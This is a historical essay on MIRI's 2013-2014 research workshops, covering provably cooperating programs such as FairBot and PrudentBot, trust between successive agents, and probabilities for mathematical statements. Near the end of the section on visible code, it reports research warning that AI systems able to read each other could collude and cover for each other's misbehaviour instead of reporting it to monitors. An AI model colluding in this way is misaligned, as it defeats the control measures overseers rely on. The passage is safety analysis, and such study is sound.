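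Gowers's comment was weaker evidence than MIRI made it sound. It showed that good mathematicians would read the work, but not that they would take up the problem or that solving it would make AI safer. It also came too late to influence the decision much, because MIRI released the draft in the last ten days of its three months of planning. Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) includes a video of the talk.

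The November workshop had a clearer influence on the method. MIRI called it "surprisingly productive" and later said that the workshop's success had given it the idea for the whole workshop strategy. It expected a future workshop of four to eight people to cost about $5,000, a third of the cost of one month of the old visiting fellows programme and slightly less than the 2009 budget for one paper on anthropics. MIRI also planned to host visiting fellows again, but now wanted people with a mathematical bent who would work on its research agenda.

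MIRI was in less of a hurry to hire, partly because of money. It also wanted to learn how to produce this kind of research before committing to salaries, and thought it could learn more by running small workshops with different people and formats. This was sensible, though MIRI was relying heavily on one week in which a participant had arrived with an unusually good idea. Nobody could tell from a single trial whether four was the right number of people, or whether the next group would include someone like Christiano.

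In April MIRI announced that its executive assistant, Ioven Fables, would leave because its new focus on technical research meant it no longer needed a full-time assistant. In October Yudkowsky was still describing much the same priorities, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He wanted to gather and pay people who could map out the theoretical problems, hold research workshops, and leave as much community-building as possible to CFAR.

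MIRI celebrated its relaunch on 11 April with a party in San Francisco, where researchers stood beside poster boards and explained their work. Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician from Berkeley, gave a short talk on the Löbian obstacle and how the new probabilistic logic might help overcome it. Another guest, Daniel Dewey of Oxford, had started calling the obstacle the "Löbstacle". Both were in town for the second research workshop, to which MIRI had invited the four from the first workshop and eight other people.

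## The workshop of April 2013: a three-week trial of people and problems

The second research workshop ran in Berkeley from 3 to 24 April 2013. In November four people had spent a week on one problem. This time MIRI wanted to gather as many people and tackle as many open problems as it could, to find out quickly which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute later.

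Eight newcomers joined the original four. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey came from Oxford, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley, Patrick LaVictoire from Wisconsin and Benya Fallenstein from Vienna. MIRI's plan, announced in March, was for all twelve to work together until 11 April and for the original four then to continue alone. That came to about 160 person-days, five times as many as in November. Five people ended up staying for all three weeks. If the others kept to the plan, most of the newcomers had a nine-day trial.

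Participants made the most progress on three problems. They found a better version of November's reflection principle and improved parametric polymorphism, an approach of Fallenstein's to the Löbian obstacle. They also extended LaVictoire's earlier work on cooperation between programs, which led to the workshop's main paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, MIRI ranked it "among the clearer examples of theoretical progress" to come from research aimed at Friendly AI.

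### What people already knew

Under the scoring given earlier, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Like Vladimir Slepnev on LessWrong before them, Barasz and colleagues studied the version in which the players are programs that read each other's code before they move.

The idea is older than LessWrong. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling such players as programs that exchange their code, though he still considered cooperation irrational. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot.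 Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced this result in 2004 and called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because if one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 5.

A population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against one another over trivial differences in code. Giving each program a list of acceptable opponents doesn't help much, because the programmer then has to do all the reasoning beforehand. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever moves.

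### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by giving each program a code number. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent does.

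Slepnev had already shown that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection would also be consistent with their code. The paper reproduces his proof with his permission. A second version of the proof allows for two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

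1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. If B is provable, A is true for the same reason.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove them. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".

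Each program then finds the proof it needs and cooperates. The same theorem that stopped an AI from trusting its successor's proofs makes this cooperation possible. The programs can be written in different languages and even use different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common.

The programs cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also study FairBot's mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous, because the same argument applies with the moves swapped.

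### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 5 points instead of a possible 6. Barasz and colleagues considered this a mistake, though they expected some readers to find it admirable. They compared CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, since people don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

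Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger theory proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The stronger theory is Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom saying that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

DefectBot fails the first test, so PrudentBot defects against it. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 6 points.

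FairBot is a harder case. It defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this search fails, because an inconsistent theory proves everything and, by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The stronger theory assumes that consistency, so it can prove that FairBot defects, and FairBot passes the second test. Peano arithmetic can check that such a proof exists, so it can prove that PrudentBot and FairBot will each cooperate if there is a proof that the other does. This is the same loop as between two FairBots, so both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PrudentBot also provably defects against DefectBot.

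Each row below shows how many points a program gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than any of the others. To achieve this, it has to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program checks only how its opponent plays against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so it can't tell them apart.

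### Modal agents and the search for a best one

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against that agent and against certain simpler modal agents. The name comes from modal logic, one branch of which studies provability. That branch provides a mechanical way to work out how any two modal agents will play without searching through proofs, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that used it to check the results. Slepnev had needed a separate argument for each kind of program, so this general method was probably the workshop's most important addition to his work.

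The group also looked for a best modal agent but found several obstacles. Anyone can design an opponent that punishes a particular behavior. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 1 point against it while CooperateBot gets 5. FairBot also has increasingly unpredictable versions, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some of them. Barasz and colleagues thought a TrollBot was unlikely to turn up by chance, but could not turn this into a precise reason for preferring PrudentBot.

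They acknowledged that the setting was artificial, since their proofs let the programs search without a time limit and see each other's code perfectly. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether the results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. They also had no method for games with several good outcomes, where players have to agree on which one to aim for, or for three players dividing a prize.

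### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. According to the paper, logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and with suitable limits all the paper's theorems would still hold. Critch, one of the April newcomers, later worked out the details for FairBot. His *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these would do when playing each other. All of them either wrongly predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, and he had got it wrong himself at first.

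Critch proved that the two programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The main reason is that a single proof covers every sufficiently large value of *k*. Applying that proof to a particular value adds only a few lines, whose length depends on the number of digits in *k*. Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters adds three digits to *k*, so the proof hardly grows while the space allowed for it grows a thousandfold, and eventually the proof fits within the limit.

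Critch's theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will, where the proof can be somewhat longer if the opponent's code is longer. The programs don't have to be copies or have the same limit on proof length. Critch started looking for the result largely because Paul Christiano believed it should exist, and he thanked LaVictoire and Taylor for helping him check his ideas. All three had been at the April workshop.

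Nobody has a useful estimate of how large *k* must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents this to mathematicians as an open problem, part of which is to establish a technical condition that Critch's theorem needs. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but without an estimate of *k*, a programmer can't tell how much computation it would take.

Duclaux and colleagues have since checked FairBot's cooperation with itself in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Their code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. They also settled an open question about how DupocBot, a FairBot with limited proofs, plays against its mirror image. Their proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in both programs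 turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Its second test often requires a proof that another program's search has failed. A computer can always confirm the failure by checking every possible proof up to the limit, but writing out that check as a proof could take far more space than the limit allows. Whether a much shorter proof exists is an open problem in logic. PrudentBot could use a larger limit for its second test, but nobody knows how much larger it would have to be. The 2014 paper's assurance about limited proofs therefore left out a serious practical difficulty.

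### Playing with visible code

Some researchers avoid proofs altogether by having a program run its opponent's code and copy the result. The program must occasionally cooperate without running that code, so that the chain of simulations ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a FairBot of this kind can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. So the choice between the two methods need not create new cliques.

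Competitors found such programs difficult to write. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the best-performing programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them.

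Language models can now also write and read the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

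They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play ten-round games against each other. After each game, the copies saw their opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Their instructions were to maximize their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive where it helped. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

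This only weakly supports the ideas of 2013. Players of a repeated game can cooperate without reading any code, because they can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. FairBot was designed for a single round, where this is impossible. The models' programs also did not search for proofs. In a second game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers always took over completely in a simulated population where successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could take over.

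Duclaux and colleagues also dropped the assumption that programs see each other perfectly. In their simulations, a program received a clue about which of eight programs it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with that opponent. When programs needed to be 80% confident, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the clue removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate when the clue removed 14%. The sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proving that searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared when programs knew a lot about each other, but not at a single threshold.

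Participants in the April workshop wanted programs to cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation as a possible danger, because some plans for controlling AI systems rely on one system to report another's misbehaviour. If each system gains by reporting but both do better when both stay silent, "cooperating" means covering for each other. Their results suggest that designers should limit what such systems can find out about one another.

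### Who came back

MIRI's workshop attendance lists are the best available evidence of whom it wanted to see again, though they don't record who turned down an invitation. The table gives each newcomer's later appearances at the research workshops up to May 2014.

| Newcomer in April 2013 | Later workshops up to May 2014 |
|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | November 2013 |
| Andrew Critch | July 2013 |
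| Daniel Dewey | November 2013 |
| Benya Fallenstein | July, November and December 2013, May 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | September 2013, May 2014 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | None |
| Jessica Taylor | None |
| Qiaochu Yuan | July 2013, May 2014 |

Six of the eight newcomers returned in that time, as did all four of the original group. These numbers make MIRI look less selective than it was, because Armstrong and Dewey came back only for the workshop in Oxford, where they already worked. The May 2014 workshop is a better guide because everyone there had attended before. Seven of its nine participants had been in Berkeley in April 2013, including three of the newcomers: Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Yuan.

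Steinhardt may have stayed away by choice. Luke Muehlhauser cited a conversation with him as an example of a common complaint among researchers that MIRI's work was too informal or unclear. Taylor's absence is also poor evidence of a rejection, since she was working for MIRI by August 2016.

Fallenstein and LaVictoire stood out most at the workshop. Each was behind one of the three problems that progressed most, and they were the only newcomers among the six people who wrote the paper on cooperation. But both had started on these ideas before they arrived. LaVictoire had helped Slepnev search for earlier research in 2012, so MIRI could have noticed him without paying for a workshop. It could not have learned from his writing, though, how well he worked with Yudkowsky. The visiting fellows had seldom had a chance to show this. Yudkowsky took part in the April workshop, and he wrote the paper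 with the people he was getting to know.

Trying many people and many problems together made the results harder to interpret. Progress on a problem could mean that the person who brought it was unusually able or that the problem was already nearly solved. Three weeks was also a short time to judge anyone. Critch was not an author of the 2014 paper and attended only one more workshop by May 2014, but in 2016 he published the theorem that made it possible, in principle, to run FairBot on a computer.

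MIRI considered the April workshop a success and decided to hold more, with fewer people and narrower subjects. It judged that the next one, in July, made less progress per day.

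## The workshops from July 2013 to May 2014: self-trust and uncertainty about mathematics

MIRI ran five more research workshops after its three-week trial in April 2013. Each lasted about a week, and all but the last had a narrower subject. Participants worked mostly on two problems: how an agent that relies on proofs can get around the Löbian obstacle and trust its successor, and what probability an agent should give to a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor disproved. MIRI's attendance lists show that new people kept arriving until the end of 2013.

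| Workshop | Place | People | New to the series | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | 3 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | 8 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | 6 | Agents that reason about themselves, logical uncertainty |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | 6 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
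| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | 0 | Various Friendly AI problems |

### July: learning from examples

One of July's newcomers, Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, had already published a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In his scheme, a random process picks one statement after another, favouring short ones, and skips any that contradict those already picked. The probability of a statement is the chance that this process makes it true.

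The group spent about a day on Demski's paper, then tried to fix its main weakness, which was that the scheme could not fully learn a general rule from examples. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. However many even numbers turn out to obey the rule, they never contradict the sentence "there is a counterexample somewhere". The scheme therefore always has some minimum chance of picking that sentence, and the probability it gives the conjecture can't approach 1.

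An obvious remedy, requiring that a system certain of every example also be certain of the general rule, is too strong. Demski (2013) explained why in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list discussion two days after the workshop. A system that started with simple facts about particular numbers would become certain of the general statements about them, then of more complicated statements built on those, until it had reached every truth of arithmetic. No program can do this, even if it may revise its guesses forever.

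Demski hoped to keep the requirement for the simplest general statements, which logicians call Π1 ("pi-one"). They have the form "for every *n*, such-and-such is true", where a computer can check each case. Goldbach's conjecture is one, and a single counterexample would refute it. Statements at the next level, Π2, have the form "for every *n* there is an *m* such that…". The twin prime conjecture is an example. It claims that beyond every number there is another pair of primes two apart, like 11 and 13. No amount of searching could refute it, since the next pair might always be further on.

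Will Sawin of Princeton proved during the workshop that even the weaker requirement has a bad consequence. If a program can approach a coherent set of probabilities by revising its guesses, and every true Π1 statement has a limiting probability of 1, then some true Π2 statement has a limiting probability of 0.

A short argument shows why. A false Π2 statement fails for some *n*, so "no *m* works for this *n*" is a true Π1 statement. The system's probability for that Π1 statement goes to 1, so its probability for the false Π2 statement goes to 0. Suppose that the probability of every true Π2 statement had a limit above 0. A Π2 statement would then be true exactly when its probability eventually stayed above some positive level. But this test has the form "there is a moment such that for every later moment…", which reverses the order of "for every" and "there is" in a Π2 statement. Logicians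 have known since the 1940s that no test of the reversed form can separate all the true Π2 statements from the false ones. So the probability of at least one true Π2 statement must go to 0. The theorem does not imply that this happens to the twin prime conjecture.

This is a serious fault, because probabilities are supposed to let a reasoner be moderately unsure where it has no proof, and this system would instead grow ever more confident that something true was false. Demski still found learning all the Π1 truths attractive, because a system that did so would also know roughly where its own probabilities would settle, much as the reflection principle of November 2012 required. Marcello Herreshoff suggested picking only Π1 sentences at random and accepting that the method would leave some more complicated statements undecided.

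MIRI rated July below April for progress per day, which is fair if we count results, since July had one main result and it was negative. But Sawin's theorem permanently ruled out a natural approach. MIRI was slow to share the details. Sawin and Demski wrote their report in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced it 17 months later.

### September: decision theory

The September workshop brought together Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev, who had done much of the earlier work on decision theory, with newcomers such as Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California and Ilya Shpitser of Southampton. They looked for well-posed problems, extended the April work on cooperating programs, and made some progress on stating updateless decision theory precisely.

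They also devised new puzzles, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. Box B now shows a number and pays $1 million if that number is prime. The Predictor chooses a prime if it expects the player to take only box B. A separate lottery draws a random number and pays $2 million if it is *not* prime. The two numbers happen to be the same, and the player doesn't know whether the number is prime. An evidential reasoner takes both boxes, because doing so is evidence that the lottery will pay. But the choice influences only the Predictor's number, not the lottery's draw, so a timeless or updateless agent takes one box. The puzzle connects decision theory with logical uncertainty, because the player has to reason about a settled fact of arithmetic without knowing it.

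The September workshop produced much less written work than the December one. In its list of workshops, which runs to 2018, MIRI still describes the September results as "being written up in various forms".

### Ways of trusting a successor

The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop in Oxford. The newcomers included Bas Steunebrink, who had worked with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that improve themselves. The Oxford discussions continued into December, when participants wrote seven short reports. Six were about self-trust and built on a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Yudkowsky had brought a draft to the April workshop, rewritten much of it afterwards, and published it in June. The paper took about two months of researchers' time.

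The attempts to get around the obstacle differ in what they let an agent believe about its successor's theory. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it proves no contradictions, which is a weaker property because false statements can be consistent with one another.

The descending series is the safest approach because every theory in it is sound. But each generation trusts only a theory weaker than its own, so an agent that starts a hundred steps above Peano arithmetic can approve only a hundred generations, and the last can't approve a successor.

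In the "infinite waterfall", theory 0 has an axiom that theory 1 is sound, theory 1 has an axiom that theory 2 is sound, and so on forever, so every generation can trust the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, wrote up a proof by Sawin and Benya Fallenstein that only one chain of theories can fit a circular definition of this kind. A chain in which every theory is inconsistent does fit. If theory 1 proves that 0 = 1, then theory 0, which has an axiom that theory 1 is sound, proves it too, and the same holds all along the chain. The plainest version of the waterfall therefore fails, because this useless chain is the only one that fits its definition. The uniqueness proof uses Löb's theorem and also gives another way of deriving it. Stiennon added that the result "might already be in the literature".

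Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a more careful version of the waterfall that is consistent if ordinary set theory is. It allows endless generations of successors, but its theories are unsound.

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ ("kappa"), for an unspecified whole number. In a simplified form, it has the extra axiom that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

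Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, and its successor follows the same rule. By the axiom, the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. It can check the present step itself, which makes κ steps in all, so it can approve the successor.

The axiom is also true, whatever number κ stands for. It holds trivially when κ is 0. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is true when κ is 6, and so is everything that follows from it. The same argument works for 7, 8 and every later number, so the agent's guarantee covers any number of steps. The drawback is that the agent's goal has to work with a countdown, as "avoid disaster for κ steps" does. The goal "make sure that someone does this eventually" fails because the axiom gives the agent no reason to trust its successor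 when κ is 0. One of Fallenstein's December reports, *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, dealt with another drawback, the loss of strength in one version of the method.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's December report, *The Procrastination Paradox*, shows how an unsound waterfall can mislead an agent. Its example is an endless line of agents, one for each day, and a button that one of them must eventually press, no matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent 0 reasons in theory 0, agent 1 in theory 1, and so on.

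1. Agent 0 considers leaving the button to agent 1.
2. Agent 1 will do only what it can prove, in theory 1, will lead to a press. It can always find something, because it can press the button itself.
3. Theory 0 has an axiom that theory 1 is sound, so agent 0 can prove that someone will press the button.
4. Agent 0 leaves the button alone.

Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button. Theory 0 has therefore proved a false statement, that somebody will press it. The theory can still be consistent, because on any given day a later agent could still press the button. If there were a last agent, it would press the button because it could not leave the job to another.

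It follows that no endless chain of sound theories can have each theory prove the next one sound, at least if a program can list their axioms. A commenter under Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop* pointed out that the proof needed a condition of this sort, and Fallenstein agreed. Theories that fail the condition wouldn't help an AI, because it could only use theories that a program can handle.

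*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a dilemma for agents that see their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. An agent that trusts its future versions too much may put off an important task forever, while one that trusts them too little can't approve successors that are obviously safe.

Probabilities do not remove the problem by themselves. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces proofs with an imaginary device that answers questions about agents, including agents that consult the device. An agent has to press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. But the device's answers can be consistent even when every agent is certain that a later one will press the button and none of them does.

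### A sound chain for a limited kind of goal

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a chain that is sound and never ends, by asking each theory to prove less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives every possible proof a code number. Theory *n* consists of Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

> If *n* is not the code number of a proof that set theory contradicts itself, then theory *n* + 1 is consistent.

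A computer can decode any particular *n* and check whether it is such a proof. If set theory is consistent, no *n* is, so each theory can do the check and prove that the next theory is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove in advance that *all* these checks will succeed, which is why Löb's theorem doesn't make the theories in the chain inconsistent.

The chain is consistent if set theory is. If set theory contained a contradiction, some number would be the first to encode a proof of it. The axiom for that number would require nothing, so its theory would be plain Peano arithmetic. The theories before it would form a finite stack on top of Peano arithmetic, which set theory can prove consistent. Set theory can therefore prove that either it or theory 0 is consistent. If theory 0 were inconsistent, set theory could prove that, and so could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem,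 only an inconsistent theory can do that.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose theory 1 proves that the world will never be destroyed, but the world is destroyed on day 500. If a computer can simulate that world, theory 1 could also prove the destruction by calculating events up to day 500, so it would be inconsistent. An agent that knows theory 1 is consistent can therefore rely on its proofs that a disaster will never happen. It can't rely on a proof that someone will eventually press a button, because no calculation up to a fixed day can show that nobody ever will.

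The theories get weaker along the chain, but only slightly. Logicians measure a theory's strength with numbers called ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein suspected that this was true from the start of the chain but had not had time to check.

A commenter objected that theory 0 proves everything the later theories prove, so nobody would have a reason to use them. Fallenstein answered that for any sound theory there is a stronger one, so by this argument nobody should use any theory. Besides, an agent using theory 0 can build a successor that uses theory 1, but not one that uses theory 0.

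Two more of the December reports dealt with self-trust. In *Fallenstein's Monster*, Nate Soares described another of Fallenstein's constructions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* considered an agent that must choose between $5 and $10. Such an agent can go wrong by proving that it would get nothing if it took the $10, which is the kind of empty "if" statement that Slepnev had worried about in 2010.

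### December: from a statistic to a single case

The remaining report, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* by Jeremy Hahn of Harvard, returned to Demski's probabilities. It listed four things the group wanted from a starting set of probabilities. A program should be able to calculate and update them quickly. The probabilities should converge as the system considers more sentences, in whatever order. No short statement should get a negligible probability unless logic rules it out. And if a system learns only that 90% of a long list of statements are true, it should give each statement a probability of about 90%.

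Demski's scheme meets the second and third conditions, but Christiano noticed that it fails the fourth. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ statements, one for each number, with no logical connection between them, and the system learns that exactly 90% are true. The random process in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement it comes to. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses, half of those statements are false, which uses up the 10% that are allowed to be false, so all the rest must be true.

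This would be harmless if the process took the statements in a random order, but it tends to reach those with short descriptions first, and so gives them a probability of about 50%. One of Hahn's examples is the number obtained by multiplying π by an enormous tower of sevens and keeping the last hundred digits before the decimal point. Nothing suggests that the statement about this number is special, but the scheme treats it as a likely exception to the rule because the number has a short description.

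One reader thought that Hahn had applied the statistic wrongly, and argued that if the process treats all the statements alike, one can get the right answer by throwing out every result that doesn't fit the statistic. Hahn apologized in case there was "something fishy" in a report written in such a rush, and replied with a smaller example in which the order of deciding the statements matters. It has three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a fourth, *q*, which says that exactly one of the three is true. The process decides *a* first, then *q*, then *b* and *c* where logic leaves them open. When *q* comes out true, *a* is true half the time, and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each, although each should be true a third of the time because nothing distinguishes them.

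Another commenter was less worried, because a simple rule can also produce the 90%. For example, 90% of numbers are not divisible by 10, and Demski's scheme would give a rule like that far more weight than a long series of coin tosses. This helps when there is a simple rule to find, but Hahn was asking about lists that have none. The group had several ideas for a solution, but none was complete. Hahn thought the most promising was to give the system a different kind of statistic, about statements drawn at random, with short statements more likely to be drawn.

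### May 2014 and the line to logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein had shown that certain agents relying on proofs can approve similar successors if the agents can prove some simple facts about their surroundings. In May 2014, the month of the last workshop, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that these facts hold in networks of causes and effects with a particular structure. The workshops' two main topics then became headings in MIRI's research programme, which Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

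Researchers made more progress on logical uncertainty. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Demski and colleagues, took up a problem close to Hahn's. Some numbers are so large that no fast program can work out how they begin. In a series of such numbers whose first digits follow the usual pattern, known as Benford's law, about 30% begin with a 1. A sensible system should therefore give a probability of about 30% to "this number begins with a 1", even though each such statement is either true or false.

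Later in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which gave a much more general answer. Three of the five, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor and Soares, had attended at least one of the 2013 and 2014 workshops. Their method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a system that gives the statement a probability of 50% must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. The prices are good enough if no fast trading program that can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them.

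This deals with Hahn's kind of problem, at least in the long run. Suppose that 90% of a series of statements are true, with no pattern that a fast program could detect, and that the system keeps selling shares in them for 50 cents. A trader who bought one share in each would make an average of 40 cents a share, and the profits would grow without limit as the proofs came in. The system must therefore move its prices towards 90 cents.

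Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that meets this standard, though it is far too slow to use, and there is no useful limit on how long its prices take to become accurate. It does not learn every Π1 truth, which is how it avoids the trap Sawin found. If its axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

It is now settled that a program can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements in the long run, and that it can't do so while becoming certain of every true Π1 statement. The limits on endless chains of theories are settled too. Nobody has a comparable answer on how a realistic agent should trust its successor. After a workshop in the summer of 2015, *Vingean Reflection* reported that the known methods could handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". Because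 no example remained on which these methods failed, it was hard to see what to work on next.

One approach was to build small working models. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both attended the Oxford workshop, presented a paper in 2015 on how HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer, can reason about itself. According to MIRI's *New paper*, they planned to model toy agents inside such systems next, using a technique related to parametric polymorphism.

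Most recent work has moved from proofs to expected utility, as in the sketches that Demski and colleagues published in March 2025. A later set of notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers the case where an agent is slightly wrong about what its future self will consider best. In this version of the argument, the error carries through to the final result without growing. But the agent can be sure it has no reason to rewrite itself only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and the notes do not show that this happens.

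### How good was the research?

MIRI judged that it had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as from 2000 to 2012 combined, and possibly more. The earlier total was easy to match because little of that work was technical. MIRI added that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than everyone had made in 2013, a claim outsiders could not check.

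The quality was uneven. The December results were written up during the workshop and just after it, so readers could see them within about a week, when July's main result was still unpublished. But the write-ups were rough, as Hahn admitted, and researchers were already complaining that MIRI's work was too informal. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein suggested that readers begin with an introduction by John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside. December was Baez's first workshop, and he wrote two blog posts about it. Having an established mathematician explain the problems to his own readers was useful, but MIRI also needed to be able to explain them itself.

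MIRI blamed some of the roughness on inexperience. Nearly all the 2013 participants were under 30 and had published little. MIRI thought that older researchers would know more of the related results and be better at writing for journals. MIRI did attract some expert attention. It mentions that Nik Weaver, who had written a paper in response to *Tiling Agents*, came for the first day of the December workshop and gave a tutorial on his alternative. But the workshops led to less independent work than MIRI had hoped.

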